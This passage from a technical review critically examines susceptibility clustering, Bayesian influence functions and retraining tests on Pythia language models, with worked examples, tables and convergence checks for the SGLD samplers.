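Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to express a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The features often correspond to patterns people can recognise. No ready-made SAEs existed for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used three from Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

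They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of up to 30 examples. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. To check that the features were specific, they also measured activity on 20 other random clusters, where nearly all the features were active less than 5% of the time.

A feature can pass both tests while being less specific than the cluster it matches. A feature that is active on every opening bracket will match the cluster of brackets in function calls, and it will rarely be active on other clusters because most of them contain no brackets. In fact, one feature matches three of the clusters of "and". The comparison shows that both methods find many of the same common patterns, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had also tried to match groups that share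 only a token.

Their other comparison tests whether the loss landscape matters. They set nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the localized posterior and leaves plain Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. The same clustering procedure found 288 clusters, which averaged 567 tokens and together covered about 21% of the sample. These clusters contained a narrower range of tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance instead of 71%, which means the responses of the model's components were more alike.

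Using the loss clearly improves the results in Pythia-14M, but plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters. Finding a cluster therefore isn't by itself good evidence of structure that can be found only by using the loss landscape.

### The same clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues then computed susceptibility vectors for the same tokens in five larger models, with 31 million, 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They built a new graph from each model's vectors but kept the 510 groups they had found in Pythia-14M, and measured those groups' conductance in each new graph.

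They report that the clusters' conductance is "significantly below 1" in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. They plot each cluster's value but give no averages, so the published numbers don't show whether the clusters become looser as models grow.

Sampling noise can't easily explain this result, because each model had its own chains, and noise in the chains for Pythia-14M couldn't make the same tokens neighbours in Pythia-1.4B. The clusters therefore reflect something that the models share.

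However, a cluster can easily have a conductance below 1 in so large a graph. An average cluster contains 0.125% of the tokens, so a random set of that size has about 0.125% of its neighbours inside it and a conductance of about 0.999. A cluster with a tenth of its neighbours inside would have 80 times as many as expected by chance, but its conductance would still be 0.9.

Conductance also depends on cluster size. A cluster of 20 tokens can contain at most 19 of each member's 45 nearest neighbours, so its conductance would be about 0.58 at best if all edges had the same weight. The actual values therefore matter, and it would help to compare each cluster with random sets of the same size.

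The test also can't show what is new in a larger model. Take the eight punctuation tokens again, and suppose that A, B, E and F come from legal text and the others from code. A larger model might have ten edges: A–B, B–C, C–D, E–F, F–G, G–H, A–E, B–F, C–G and D–H. The two ways of grouping the tokens then compare as follows:

| Group | Conductance in the small model | Conductance in the larger model |
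|---|---|---|
| The full stops (A, B, C, D) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| The tokens from legal text (A, B, E, F) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Random group of four, on average | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

The cluster of full stops from the small model still does better than a random group in the larger model, so it passes the test. But grouping by type of text now works better, and the test cannot find that grouping because it only checks groups from the small model.

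### Why do the larger models have fewer clusters?

To find new groups, one has to cluster the larger models directly. Gordon and colleagues did this too:

| Model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 510 | 32 |
| 31M | 358 | 56 |
| 70M | 254 | 56 |
| 160M | 311 | 158 |
| 410M | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4B | 249 | 410 |

(The study describes its components as attention heads, but the larger models have fewer heads than this. From 70 million parameters up, each count equals the number of heads, plus the number of layers, plus two. That would fit if the researchers also included each MLP layer, the embedding and the unembedding.)

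They say that nearly all the clusters in the larger models were coherent and easy to interpret, but that most of these patterns were already present in Pythia-14M. One would expect a model with 100 times as many parameters to distinguish more patterns in text. They offer three possible reasons for the lower counts.

**Harder sampling** is the most worrying possibility, since it would mean the measurement gets worse as models grow. Ji and colleagues found a related problem on Pythia-1B: when they made the localization strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the draws came only from the prior, the Gaussian around the checkpoint. In Pythia-14M, the same kind of noise gave 288 clusters, which is within the range of the larger models' counts. This could easily be a coincidence, but repeating the Gaussian comparison on Pythia-1.4B would show whether the loss still makes a difference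 there.

A simpler check would be to compute the vectors twice from separate chains and see whether each token keeps the same neighbours. If the neighbours change, sampling noise is obscuring structure, and more draws should increase the number of clusters.

**Noisier distances** could also be a problem because the vectors of larger models have more entries. If every entry has an independent error of the same size, the random variation in the squared distance between two tokens grows with the square root of the number of entries. It is about 3.6 times as large with 410 entries as with 32. If a pattern involves only a few heads, the real difference between tokens doesn't grow as much. Rescaling every component to the same variance makes this worse, because a component that contains only noise then counts as much as an informative one.

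The number of entries can't be the whole explanation, and the table gives it only limited support. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B have almost the same number of clusters, although the first has 56 components and the second has 410. The 31-million-parameter model also has 56 components, but its cluster count differs from Pythia-70M's by over 100.

**Responses to more modes** could blur the clusters even with perfect sampling. If a larger model responds to ten patterns in the same token, the token's vector mixes ten responses and may not lie close to any one cluster. The procedure puts each token in at most one cluster, so it can't represent such a mixture. This would be the most encouraging explanation for the method, because a better analysis could still find the structure.

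Gordon and colleagues suggest using dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, to describe each susceptibility vector as a sum of a few learned directions. If the larger models respond to more modes, this should recover more patterns from Pythia-1.4B than from Pythia-14M. No such results seem to have appeared yet.

Most of the fall in the counts happens between 14 and 70 million parameters, and the next twentyfold increase in size changes them little. One might expect a steadier fall if bigger models simply had more overlapping modes. But the procedure picks its seeds at random and the study reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much a count would vary for the same model.

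The clustering procedure may also affect the number of clusters found. A seed in the main body removes thousands of tokens at once, so if more of a larger model's tokens lie in the main body, small groups near it could be removed too. Or the larger models might merge several narrow clusters into broader ones, which would lower the count without losing any structure. The study reports only the number of clusters for these models, not their average size, so we can't tell.

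### Could shared tokens explain the result?

Clusters might persist across models because many clusters consist mostly of one token. If a random disturbance makes a model more likely to predict commas in general, the loss falls on all the commas in the sample. Their losses then rise and fall together, which gives them similar susceptibility vectors. This could happen in a model of any size, whether or not it used commas in an interesting way.

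The clusters in Pythia-14M have an average token entropy of 1.23, which corresponds to a cluster with two or three equally common tokens, depending on the units. Some clusters are much more varied.

Suppose the sample contains 5,000 opening brackets, 1,000 of them in a cluster of brackets from function calls. If a larger model grouped all the brackets together regardless of use, a function-call bracket would have only other brackets as neighbours, and about a fifth of them would be from its own cluster. The cluster's conductance would be about 0.8, so it would pass the test easily, even though the larger model no longer separated function-call brackets from the rest, which was what made the cluster interesting.

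Shared tokens can't explain all the clusters in Pythia-14M, because some clusters separate different uses of one token and others join different tokens with the same use. But some of these distinctions may not depend on grammatical role. Asterisks used for multiplication come mostly from mathematics problems, and those used for italics come mostly from scientific articles, so a model could separate them by the type of text or the preceding token.

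The small transformer provides some evidence that shared tokens alone don't produce the whole pattern. Wang and colleagues found that spaces and newlines were spread fairly evenly along their map at step 900 and gathered only later in training, so learning did matter there. However, their categories are much broader than the Pythia clusters, and their model was far smaller.

A fairer test would compare each cluster with other sets of occurrences of the same token instead of with random sets. For the brackets, one would build a graph of only the 5,000 brackets and check whether the function-call brackets still cluster together in the larger model. One could also report the clusters with many different tokens separately, since a shared token can't explain those.

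Pythia's untrained checkpoints offer another test, which wouldn't require training anything. If the theory of modes is right, an untrained model doesn't yet respond to patterns in the data, so the clusters should have a conductance near 1. If their conductance were already well below 1, the architecture and the shared tokens would explain at least part of the result.

### Missing links to heads and training

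The most interesting result in the small transformer was the link between induction patterns in text and particular heads. The Pythia study doesn't repeat this result. It clusters tokens but doesn't identify which heads are responsible for the clusters or disable those heads to check, and its list of cluster categories doesn't include induction.

Baker and colleagues didn't expect principal components alone to be enough in larger models, which recognise more complicated patterns. They describe their results as evidence that simple analysis finds simple patterns in simple models, and leave open whether more complex analysis can find complex patterns in complex models. The cluster study included only one model with more than a billion parameters, Pythia-1.4B. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 study of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers, but it is unclear from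 their summary whether the study used susceptibilities or LLCs.

Following the clusters through training would help show whether they reflect what a large model has learned, but it would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of analyzing one checkpoint at about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so all 154 checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $770,000. Ten well-spaced checkpoints would cost about $50,000, and possibly much less, since their preliminary work suggests that a small selection of the heads may be enough.

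Changing the training data would be a stronger test than watching a fixed run. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to relate changes in the data to changes in the model's structure, and Gordon and colleagues suggest reversing the calculation to choose data that would produce a desired change. If adding function calls to the training data changed the heads that susceptibilities had associated with function-call brackets, and mostly did not change other heads, that would link a cluster to something inside the model.

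## What do Bayesian influence functions show on Pythia-2.8B, and do they predict retraining?

Susceptibility clusters group tokens that a model handles similarly, but they don't show which training text caused the model to do so. Training data attribution tries to identify that text. Its classical method is the influence function, developed in statistics in the 1970s, and the Bayesian influence function (BIF) is a recent alternative.

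### From the inverse Hessian to a covariance

Suppose that training ends at a minimum of the total training loss. The gradients of the individual examples cancel there. If example i now gets a little extra weight δ, its gradient gᵢ upsets the balance by δgᵢ, and the minimum moves until the curvature restores it. The weights shift by −δH⁻¹gᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient gⱼ of a query's loss gives the change in that loss, and dividing by δ gives the classical influence:

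IF(i, j) = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

In each direction, the formula multiplies the two gradients and divides by the curvature. For example, a steep direction with a curvature of 10 and gradients of 1 contributes −0.1. A nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.001 and gradients of only 0.1 contributes −10, a hundred times as much. If the curvature is zero, the formula is undefined. Large networks have many flat and nearly flat directions, and a single example's gradient can easily point along one, because only the sum of the gradients has to be zero. The derivation also requires a single minimum nearby, but a valley floor like the curve ab = 1 is a continuous line of minima.

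The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to every curvature. With γ = 1, the steep direction contributes −0.09 and the flat one −0.01, which is more sensible. But damping amounts to penalizing distance from the trained weights, so the scores no longer estimate the effect of retraining without that penalty. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, treats the scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without that sentence.

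Kreer and colleagues show how the BIF is related to the damped formula. Assume that the checkpoint is a minimum and that the localized posterior is roughly Gaussian around it. Its covariance matrix is then (H + γI)⁻¹, because the loss contributes H to the curvature of the exponent and the distance penalty contributes γ in every direction. Next, replace each loss by a straight-line approximation, ℓᵢ(w) ≈ ℓᵢ(w*) + gᵢᵀ(w − w*). The covariance of two linear functions of a Gaussian is easy to write down, and it gives

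BIF(i, j) ≈ −gⱼᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ gᵢ

This is the damped classical influence, with the localization strength as the damping. When the sampler uses a tempered posterior, H is nβ times the Hessian of the average loss.

The exact BIF contains further terms, the next of which is −½ tr(Hⱼ Σ Hᵢ Σ), where Σ is (H + γI)⁻¹ and Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the Hessians of the two individual losses. Kreer and colleagues count this sensitivity to higher-order geometry as an advantage. The extra term vanishes in the classical limit, because H grows with the amount of data and the term contains H⁻¹ twice. But the language runs use nβ values between 30 and 2,000, which are far from that limit.

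The extra term could even be larger than the linear one. In a direction where H + γ is 100, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and each loss has a curvature of 5, the linear part of the covariance is 2 × 3 / 100 = 0.06 and the curvature part is ½ × 25 / 10,000 = 0.00125. Across 10,000 such directions with random gradient signs, the linear parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 6, positive or negative. The curvature parts all have the same sign and add up to 12.5. The BIF would then mostly reflect that damaging the network raises the loss on both texts, which is true of almost any two texts.

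Something similar may explain an odd result in the study's image experiments, which used the classifier Inception-v1. The BIF's lowest-ranked training images had scores about a tenth the size of its highest-ranked ones, so hardly any images scored as strongly harmful. EK-FAC's scores were of similar size at both ends of its ranking. Kreer and colleagues suggest instead that their sampler settings were too coarse to capture the distinctions that make one image harmful to another.

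*Daunce* (2025) estimates the covariance without a Langevin chain. It trains a set of models a little further, each on a differently perturbed objective, and takes the covariance of the losses across those models.

### Matching tokens in Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues used the BIF to compute the influence between individual tokens of Pile text in Pythia-2.8B, then looked at which tokens had the most strongly correlated losses. "She" matched the French "elle", and "3" matched "three". The token "objectives" matched "goals", "motives" and the beginning of "Maximizing". Other matches paired countries with countries, years with years, and jargon with jargon.

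These are correlations, which are covariances divided by the standard deviations of the two losses. In the invented five-draw example, the covariance of 0.026 becomes a correlation of 0.026 / (0.141 × 0.2) = 0.92. The division discards the size of the effect. If the training example's loss had varied a hundred times less, the correlation would still be 0.92, but the predicted effect of extra weight on that example would be a hundred times smaller. A high correlation between "She" and "elle" therefore means that the same disturbances of the weights help or hurt both tokens, but training on "elle" might not noticeably improve the model on "She".

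The examples show that the method can find more than repeated strings. "She" and its French translation "elle" are spelled differently, and sampling noise is unlikely to repeatedly rank a translation near the top.

These examples can't establish how often this happens. A run the size of the study's cost comparison scores up to 162 million pairs of tokens, and readers see a few dozen hand-picked ones. A fair count would start from a fixed list, say 500 pairs of translations that both occur in the sample, and report how often the translation ranked first. It would also need a comparison with simpler methods. The model's own embeddings presumably place "3" near "three" already. Plain Gaussian noise on the weights might do so too, since it produced more than half as many susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M as the full method did. Kreer and colleagues report neither comparison for the token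 matches.

### One prompt, two methods

Kreer and colleagues also ran EK-FAC and the BIF on a query from Grosse and colleagues (2023), *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A user asks an assistant "What is your objective function?", and the assistant replies in nearly 90 words that its aim is to be helpful and that it has no hidden motives. Each method ranked 400 sequences from the Pile by their influence on that reply in Pythia-2.8B.

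EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable by replacing it with the Fisher information matrix, ignoring interactions between layers, and approximating each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries, but the two factors have a million entries each. A correction to the eigenvalues recovers some of the lost accuracy. The remaining error doesn't go away with more data, because it comes from the assumed structure.

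Kreer and colleagues write that both methods "perform poorly" here, and that a person would not see why the top three sequences from either one mattered. The BIF's top sequences mostly shared tokens with the reply. Full stops correlated with full stops, "service" with "services" and "serving", and "myself" with "my". In one sequence, "for" and "to" supplied most of the influence. Grosse and colleagues had found the same pattern with EK-FAC. Influential text tends to share words with the query in small models, and shares ideas with it only in larger ones.

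The small model and the small pool of text are both possible explanations. The 400 sequences may well include nothing about an assistant's goals. Summing influence over the whole reply probably hurts as well. A reply of this length and a sequence of 150 tokens make well over 10,000 pairs of tokens, so thousands of weak matches between common words can outweigh a handful of meaningful ones. That would explain why the BIF looks better token by token, which is how Kreer and colleagues recommend using it. The EK-FAC software they used gives the influence of each training token on the entire reply, so they couldn't compare the two methods token by token.

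They also found that EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when they reran it with identical settings, probably because it estimates the Fisher matrix from randomly sampled model outputs. The BIF's rankings changed less, even between different sampler settings. That doesn't show the BIF's rankings are correct, and nobody knows the right ranking for this prompt.

The two methods agreed much more on images. They ranked the same training image as most influential for three of the study's four query images.

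### Is the BIF cheaper?

Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on several sizes of Pythia, using four A100 GPUs, the same 400 sequences and 18 queries. On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used about the same peak GPU memory. EK-FAC also had to store its factors on disk, which took 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B.

Almost all of EK-FAC's time went into fitting those factors, for which Kreer and colleagues used a million texts chosen to represent the Pile. The fitted factors can be reused for any number of later queries, but the comparison counts the full fitting time against only 18. The headline figure depends entirely on this choice, though Kreer and colleagues state that fitting the factors is worth the time only for someone who wants enough influence scores.

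We can get a rough idea of the trade-off by counting forward passes through one sequence, with a backward pass counted as two. The second column imagines the same 18 queries against a much larger pool of training text:

| Work | 400 training sequences | 1 million training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| BIF, 2,000 draws | 1.0 million | 2.0 billion |
| EK-FAC, fitting | 3 million | 3 million |
| EK-FAC, scoring | 0.02 million | 54 million |

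By this count, the fit should take about three times as long as the BIF run, not a hundred times, so other factors must explain the rest of the gap. EK-FAC decomposes matrices for every layer, which takes compute that grows with the cube of the layer's width. It also ran with an extreme memory-saving option that moves part of the work to the CPU, because the job ran out of memory without it. That option therefore partly explains both the equal memory use and the slow running time. The texts used for fitting may also have been longer than 150 tokens, in which case the table understates the work of fitting.

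The second column matters more. With 2,000 draws, the BIF requires 2,000 forward passes for each extra training sequence. EK-FAC needs at most one gradient for each pairing with a query, or 54 passes for 18 queries. Even if we take the hundredfold gap at face value and count the fit as 100 million passes, EK-FAC takes less compute overall beyond around 50,000 training sequences. EK-FAC therefore has the advantage in most attribution work, which usually means searching a large training set for the source of a behaviour. The BIF is better suited to a small pool of text, or to measuring influence between single tokens. Kreer and colleagues conclude more or less the same.

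The timings also compare two methods whose accuracy at this size is unknown. Both can be made faster by doing less: the BIF with fewer draws, EK-FAC with fewer texts in the fit. A useful benchmark would report the time each needs to reach a given accuracy. Without that requirement, the winner would be gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian altogether and just multiplies the two gradients:

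GradSim(i, j) = gⱼᵀ gᵢ

It needs one gradient per sequence, or about 1,250 passes for all 418 sequences, roughly 800 times fewer than the BIF. Kreer and colleagues left it out of the timings but included it in their retraining tests.

The timings also leave out tuning. EK-FAC worked with its software's default settings, whereas the BIF requires choosing a step size, a temperature and a localization strength, and each trial of new values means another run.

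### How to score a prediction about retraining

The most direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model without the example and see what changes. One example rarely changes much, so researchers usually leave out many at once. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) works like this:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, predict a query's loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
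3. Retrain the model on each subset and measure the actual loss.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average over queries.

Say that three examples A, B and C have influences of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 on a query:

| Subset | Sum of influences | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.4 | 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| A and C | −0.1 | 2 | 3.1 | 3 |
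| B and C | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2 |

The method ranked the best subset correctly but swapped the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.

However, it may be impossible to predict the results of retraining perfectly. Two models trained on the same data will still differ if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order, and no score based on the data can predict that difference. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) avoids this by resuming every retraining run from the same stored optimizer state, with the data in the same order, so that the outcome depends only on how much weight each example is given.

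No theorem guarantees that the BIF will do well on this test. The BIF describes how an average over a posterior responds to the data, whereas the test uses individual networks trained by gradient descent. Kreer and colleagues expect a good score because they hypothesize that such training approximates Bayesian inference.

### An image classifier

Their main test used ResNet-9, an image network with about 2 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They set aside 2,500 training images for a warm-up, leaving 47,500, and used all 10,000 test images as queries. Each round used 100 retrained networks, and they repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

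The BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well. The BIF was slightly better when the pool of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large, though the difference for the large pool was within the margin of error. Both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with random projections. TRAK normally averages over several trained models, but here it had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF because fitting EK-FAC takes little time on such a small network.

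The BIF's small lead on small pools could come from its higher-order terms or from errors in EK-FAC's approximation, so Kreer and colleagues do not credit it to the higher-order terms.

The variation between seeds is more troubling. Within one seed, the scores for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together, but all three changed substantially from one seed to the next. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of removing data. Random variation between training runs could be part of the explanation. Another part could be that the network used to compute the influence scores had trained for eight passes through the data, while the retrained networks trained for only one.

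### Pythia-14M

The only LDS test of the BIF on a language model used Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues took the checkpoint at step 45,000 and fine-tuned it on English Wikipedia text, cut into 4,096 training sequences and 256 evaluation sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They fine-tuned 100 copies, each on a random half of the training sequences, and got these scores:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation | LDS squared |
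|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.049 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.012 |

The BIF scored half as well as EK-FAC and clearly worse than the method that ignores the loss landscape. On images, the order was reversed. EK-FAC's predictions account for about 5% of the variation in the ranks of the retrained losses, and the BIF's for about 1% (last column). The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining holds only for the image classifier.

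The spreads are as large as the BIF's score, which looks as though the ranking could be an accident. Whether it could depends on what the spreads describe, which the study doesn't spell out. A rank correlation over 100 subsets has a standard deviation of about 0.10 by chance alone, so the reported values are about what one would expect if they describe the differences between evaluation sequences. In that case the average over 256 sequences is much better determined than the spread suggests, and the gap between 0.110 and 0.221 is probably real. It's less certain than a simple calculation would imply, because all the sequences share the same 100 fine-tuned models. (As printed, the study's formula ranks the queries within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each query. That would mostly reward a method for knowing which texts are hard. The size of the spreads suggests that the code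 did it the usual way.)

The BIF's score of 0.110 is also optimistic, because it comes from the sampler settings that gave the highest LDS in a wide search, and LDS is the metric the table reports. Someone using the BIF on a new model would have no retrained copies to tune the settings against. In the image test, the scores were stable across settings as long as the chains converged, but on Pythia-14M they depended heavily on the settings.

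Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling, not to anything fundamental to the BIF, and expect better samplers to close it. They say that nobody yet understands how temperature, localization strength and step size interact in language models. The damped formula lends some support to their explanation. If γ is much larger than the curvature in most directions, (H + γI)⁻¹ is close to 1/γ times the identity, and the BIF is approximately gradient similarity divided by γ. A perfect sampler with a large enough γ should therefore come close to gradient similarity's score, at least if attention weights alone carry enough of the signal, but the estimated BIF reached only about half that score.

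The design of the test also favours gradient similarity. With a batch size of 256, half of 4,096 sequences makes only eight optimizer steps, at a low learning rate. Over so few small steps, the change in a query's loss is roughly the sum of the products of its gradient with the gradients of the training sequences, which is what gradient similarity computes (apart from the rescaling that the optimizer applies to each weight). The curvature of the loss landscape has little effect. A longer fine-tuning run would be a better test of what the BIF and EK-FAC add. However, the short run does rule out a common explanation for why influence functions fail. All the copies start from one checkpoint and end close to it, so the BIF can't have failed because retraining led to a distant region that the sampler never visited.

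*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) lists several recent studies of large language models in which other influence estimates, like the BIF, corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

### What about a billion parameters?

Kreer and colleagues ran no retraining test on any model with a billion parameters or more. They describe full retraining at that scale as prohibitive, which is true of pretraining, but their fine-tuning test would be feasible. The 100 copies of Pythia-14M in that test trained on about 210 million tokens in total. The same test on Pythia-2.8B would take roughly four times as much computation as the BIF run in the timing comparison.

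Computing the influences takes most of the computation in such a test. Measuring the losses on all 4,352 sequences at every draw requires forward passes on at least 2.7 billion tokens, which takes more than four times as much computation as all 100 fine-tuning runs combined. If a researcher only wants to know how a short fine-tuning run responds to a certain change in the data, making the change and measuring the result takes less computation.

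No LDS for the BIF at this size seems to have been published since. The closest experiment is in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which used loss covariances from a 9-billion-parameter model to choose new weights for the training examples, and then retrained. These covariances are the BIF with the average training loss subtracted, so that extra weight on one example is taken from all the others. *Patterning*, an earlier paper by Wang and Murfet, tried the approach on a 3-million-parameter language model and found that removing induction patterns from the training data reduced the model's susceptibilities to those patterns almost to zero.

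The new experiment used a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers regardless of quality. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this bias with three splits. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy split, the wrong answer is in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. The base model, built on Gemma 2 9B, got 87.6% right on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

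Wang and colleagues measured how the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs varied together with the loss on each split. They asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solved for the smallest change in the training weights that should bring this about to first order. Then they trained a fresh model with those weights. They also used the same weights, without computing any new covariances, to train three other models. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five seeds:

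| Model retrained | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, which the researchers consulted when choosing their target, so it isn't a fully independent check.

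This is evidence that loss covariances from a large model can guide retraining. The changes on Easy and Hard have the intended signs in Llama and the three Gemma models. In the Gemma models they are several times the variation between seeds, but in Llama they are no larger than that variation. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with weights that depended only on how much longer the preferred answer was, and it did worse. It overshot, with 72.0% on Hard and 46.3% on Easy, and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They didn't tune this rule, though, so a weaker weighting might have done better.

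A follow-up test comes closer to checking attribution. On harmless questions that sound alarming, the new weights lowered the model's accuracy on the Easy split by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained.

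It is still a much easier test than the LDS, which asks a method to rank many random subsets it had no part in choosing. Here the researchers tried a range of targets and strengths and kept a combination that worked well on RM-Bench. The change they made was also too large for the first-order theory. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, which they handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They treat the covariances as supplying a direction for the change and say that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. Even the direction was only partly right, since the target called for a lower loss on Normal and accuracy there fell slightly in all four models. (Accuracy and loss can move apart, so this doesn't prove that the loss rose.)

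The experiment also included no EK-FAC or gradient-similarity baseline. One would be especially useful because weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model worked about as well on the 2-billion and 27-billion models. As Wang and colleagues note, this suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just the model they came from. If so, a method that needs less compute, or a smaller model, might have produced them too. Computing the covariances took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and it is unknown how much of the improvement required the covariances.

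## What proved unreliable, and is poor sampling the cause?

The weakest results at scale are the BIF's low retraining score on Pythia-14M, the decrease in the number of susceptibility clusters as models get larger, and LLC estimates in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Three explanations are plausible, and each requires a different remedy.

The chains may not have converged, meaning they stop before their draws represent the localized posterior. If so, longer chains should change the results, and repeated runs should disagree. Changing the step size should also change the results, even though the step size isn't part of the posterior's definition.

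Another possibility is that each choice of nβ and γ defines a different quantity, so there is no single right value to converge to. Fully converged chains would then produce different estimates at different settings, and running them longer would only make each estimate more precise.

Alternatively, the measurement may not track what the network computes, in which case better sampling wouldn't help. Repeated runs would agree, but the estimates would change when nothing of interest had changed in the network, or stay the same when something had.

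### Had the chains settled?

We can make a rough check using only the step size η and the localization strength γ. In a direction where the loss is completely flat, only the noise and the pull of γ act on the weights. Each step of plain SGLD multiplies the displacement from the checkpoint by 1 − ηγ/2 and then adds noise. After 2/(ηγ) steps, called the relaxation time, the pull has removed about 63% of any starting displacement.

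A chain starts at the checkpoint and spreads out at a matching rate. After t steps, the variance of a weight in a flat direction is about

(1/γ) (1 − exp(−ηγt))

which approaches its full value of 1/γ after a few relaxation times. Chains settle faster in directions where the loss curves upwards, so flat directions take the longest (leaving aside any that curve downwards).

In the BIF scaling run, η is 0.000005 and γ is 300, so the relaxation time is 2/0.0015, or about 1,333 steps. The chains have only 500 draws, and Kreer and colleagues used no burn-in. The token-level run does better, with a relaxation time of about 357 steps and 1,000 draws. The same sum for the other runs gives:

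| Run | Relaxation time (steps) | Steps per chain | Share of full variance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC, Pythia-14M | 7 | 200 | 100% |
| LLC, Pythia-1.4B | 222 | 100 | 59% |
| LLC, Pythia-2.8B | 667 | 100 | 26% |
| LLC, Pythia-6.9B | 2,222 | 100 | 9% |
| Susceptibilities, Pythia-14M | 667 | 5,500 | 100% |
| Susceptibilities, Pythia-1.4B | 667 | 16,000 | 100% |
| BIF between tokens, Pythia-2.8B | 357 | 1,000 | over 99% |
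| BIF scaling run | 1,333 | 500 | 53% |
| BIF retraining test, Pythia-14M | 20 | 300 | 100% |

These figures are for plain SGLD. The Pythia studies use preconditioning, which divides each weight's step size by roughly its typical gradient. In the scaling run, this would cut the relaxation time from 1,333 steps to about 13 for a weight with a typical gradient of 0.01, but raise it to about 13,000 for a weight with a typical gradient of 10. Gradients of single weights in a large model are usually well below 1, so preconditioning probably shortens the relaxation time for most weights. Without the gradient sizes, we can't tell from the published settings whether the chains settled.

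With that caveat, the table casts doubt on the LLC estimates for the largest models. It also makes unfinished chains a less convincing explanation for the other two weak results. The BIF did worst on the retraining test, which has one of the shortest relaxation times in the table and chains that ran for 15 relaxation times. The susceptibility chains for Pythia-1.4B ran for 24 relaxation times, compared with 8 for Pythia-14M, yet the larger model had about half as many clusters.

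A chain that has settled can still give too few independent draws. In a flat direction, draws become nearly independent only after about two relaxation times, which is 40 steps in the retraining test. Four chains of 300 draws are then equivalent to about 30 independent ones, or 15 if the 300 include the burn-in. A correlation estimated from 30 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.18, which could easily hide weak influences between texts. Steeper directions give more independent draws, so these counts are pessimistic.

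This would be easy to test on Pythia-14M, because the 100 fine-tuned copies only have to be made once. One could run 16 chains instead of four and compute the score again. If it rose towards 0.198, the score for gradient similarity, noise in the covariances would be the cause. If it stayed at 0.110, more sampling at those settings wouldn't help.

Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD for one set of LLC estimates on Pythia-1B, so the relaxation-time calculation applies to them without the caveat. For a single attention head, they set η to 0.000025 and γ to 0.012, which gives a relaxation time of nearly 7 million steps, but their chains ran for only 160. γ pulls the weights so weakly that it has practically no effect over a run this short, and the length of the chain limits how far they move. They also averaged the loss over all 160 steps, including the 100 set aside as burn-in.

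They report 49,588 finite estimates from this sweep. This equals 161 choices of weights (144 components, 16 layers and the full model) times 154 checkpoints times two versions of the bracket task, so apparently none of the estimates failed. A sampler can therefore return a finite estimate every time without getting close to its target distribution.

### Which checks did the studies publish?

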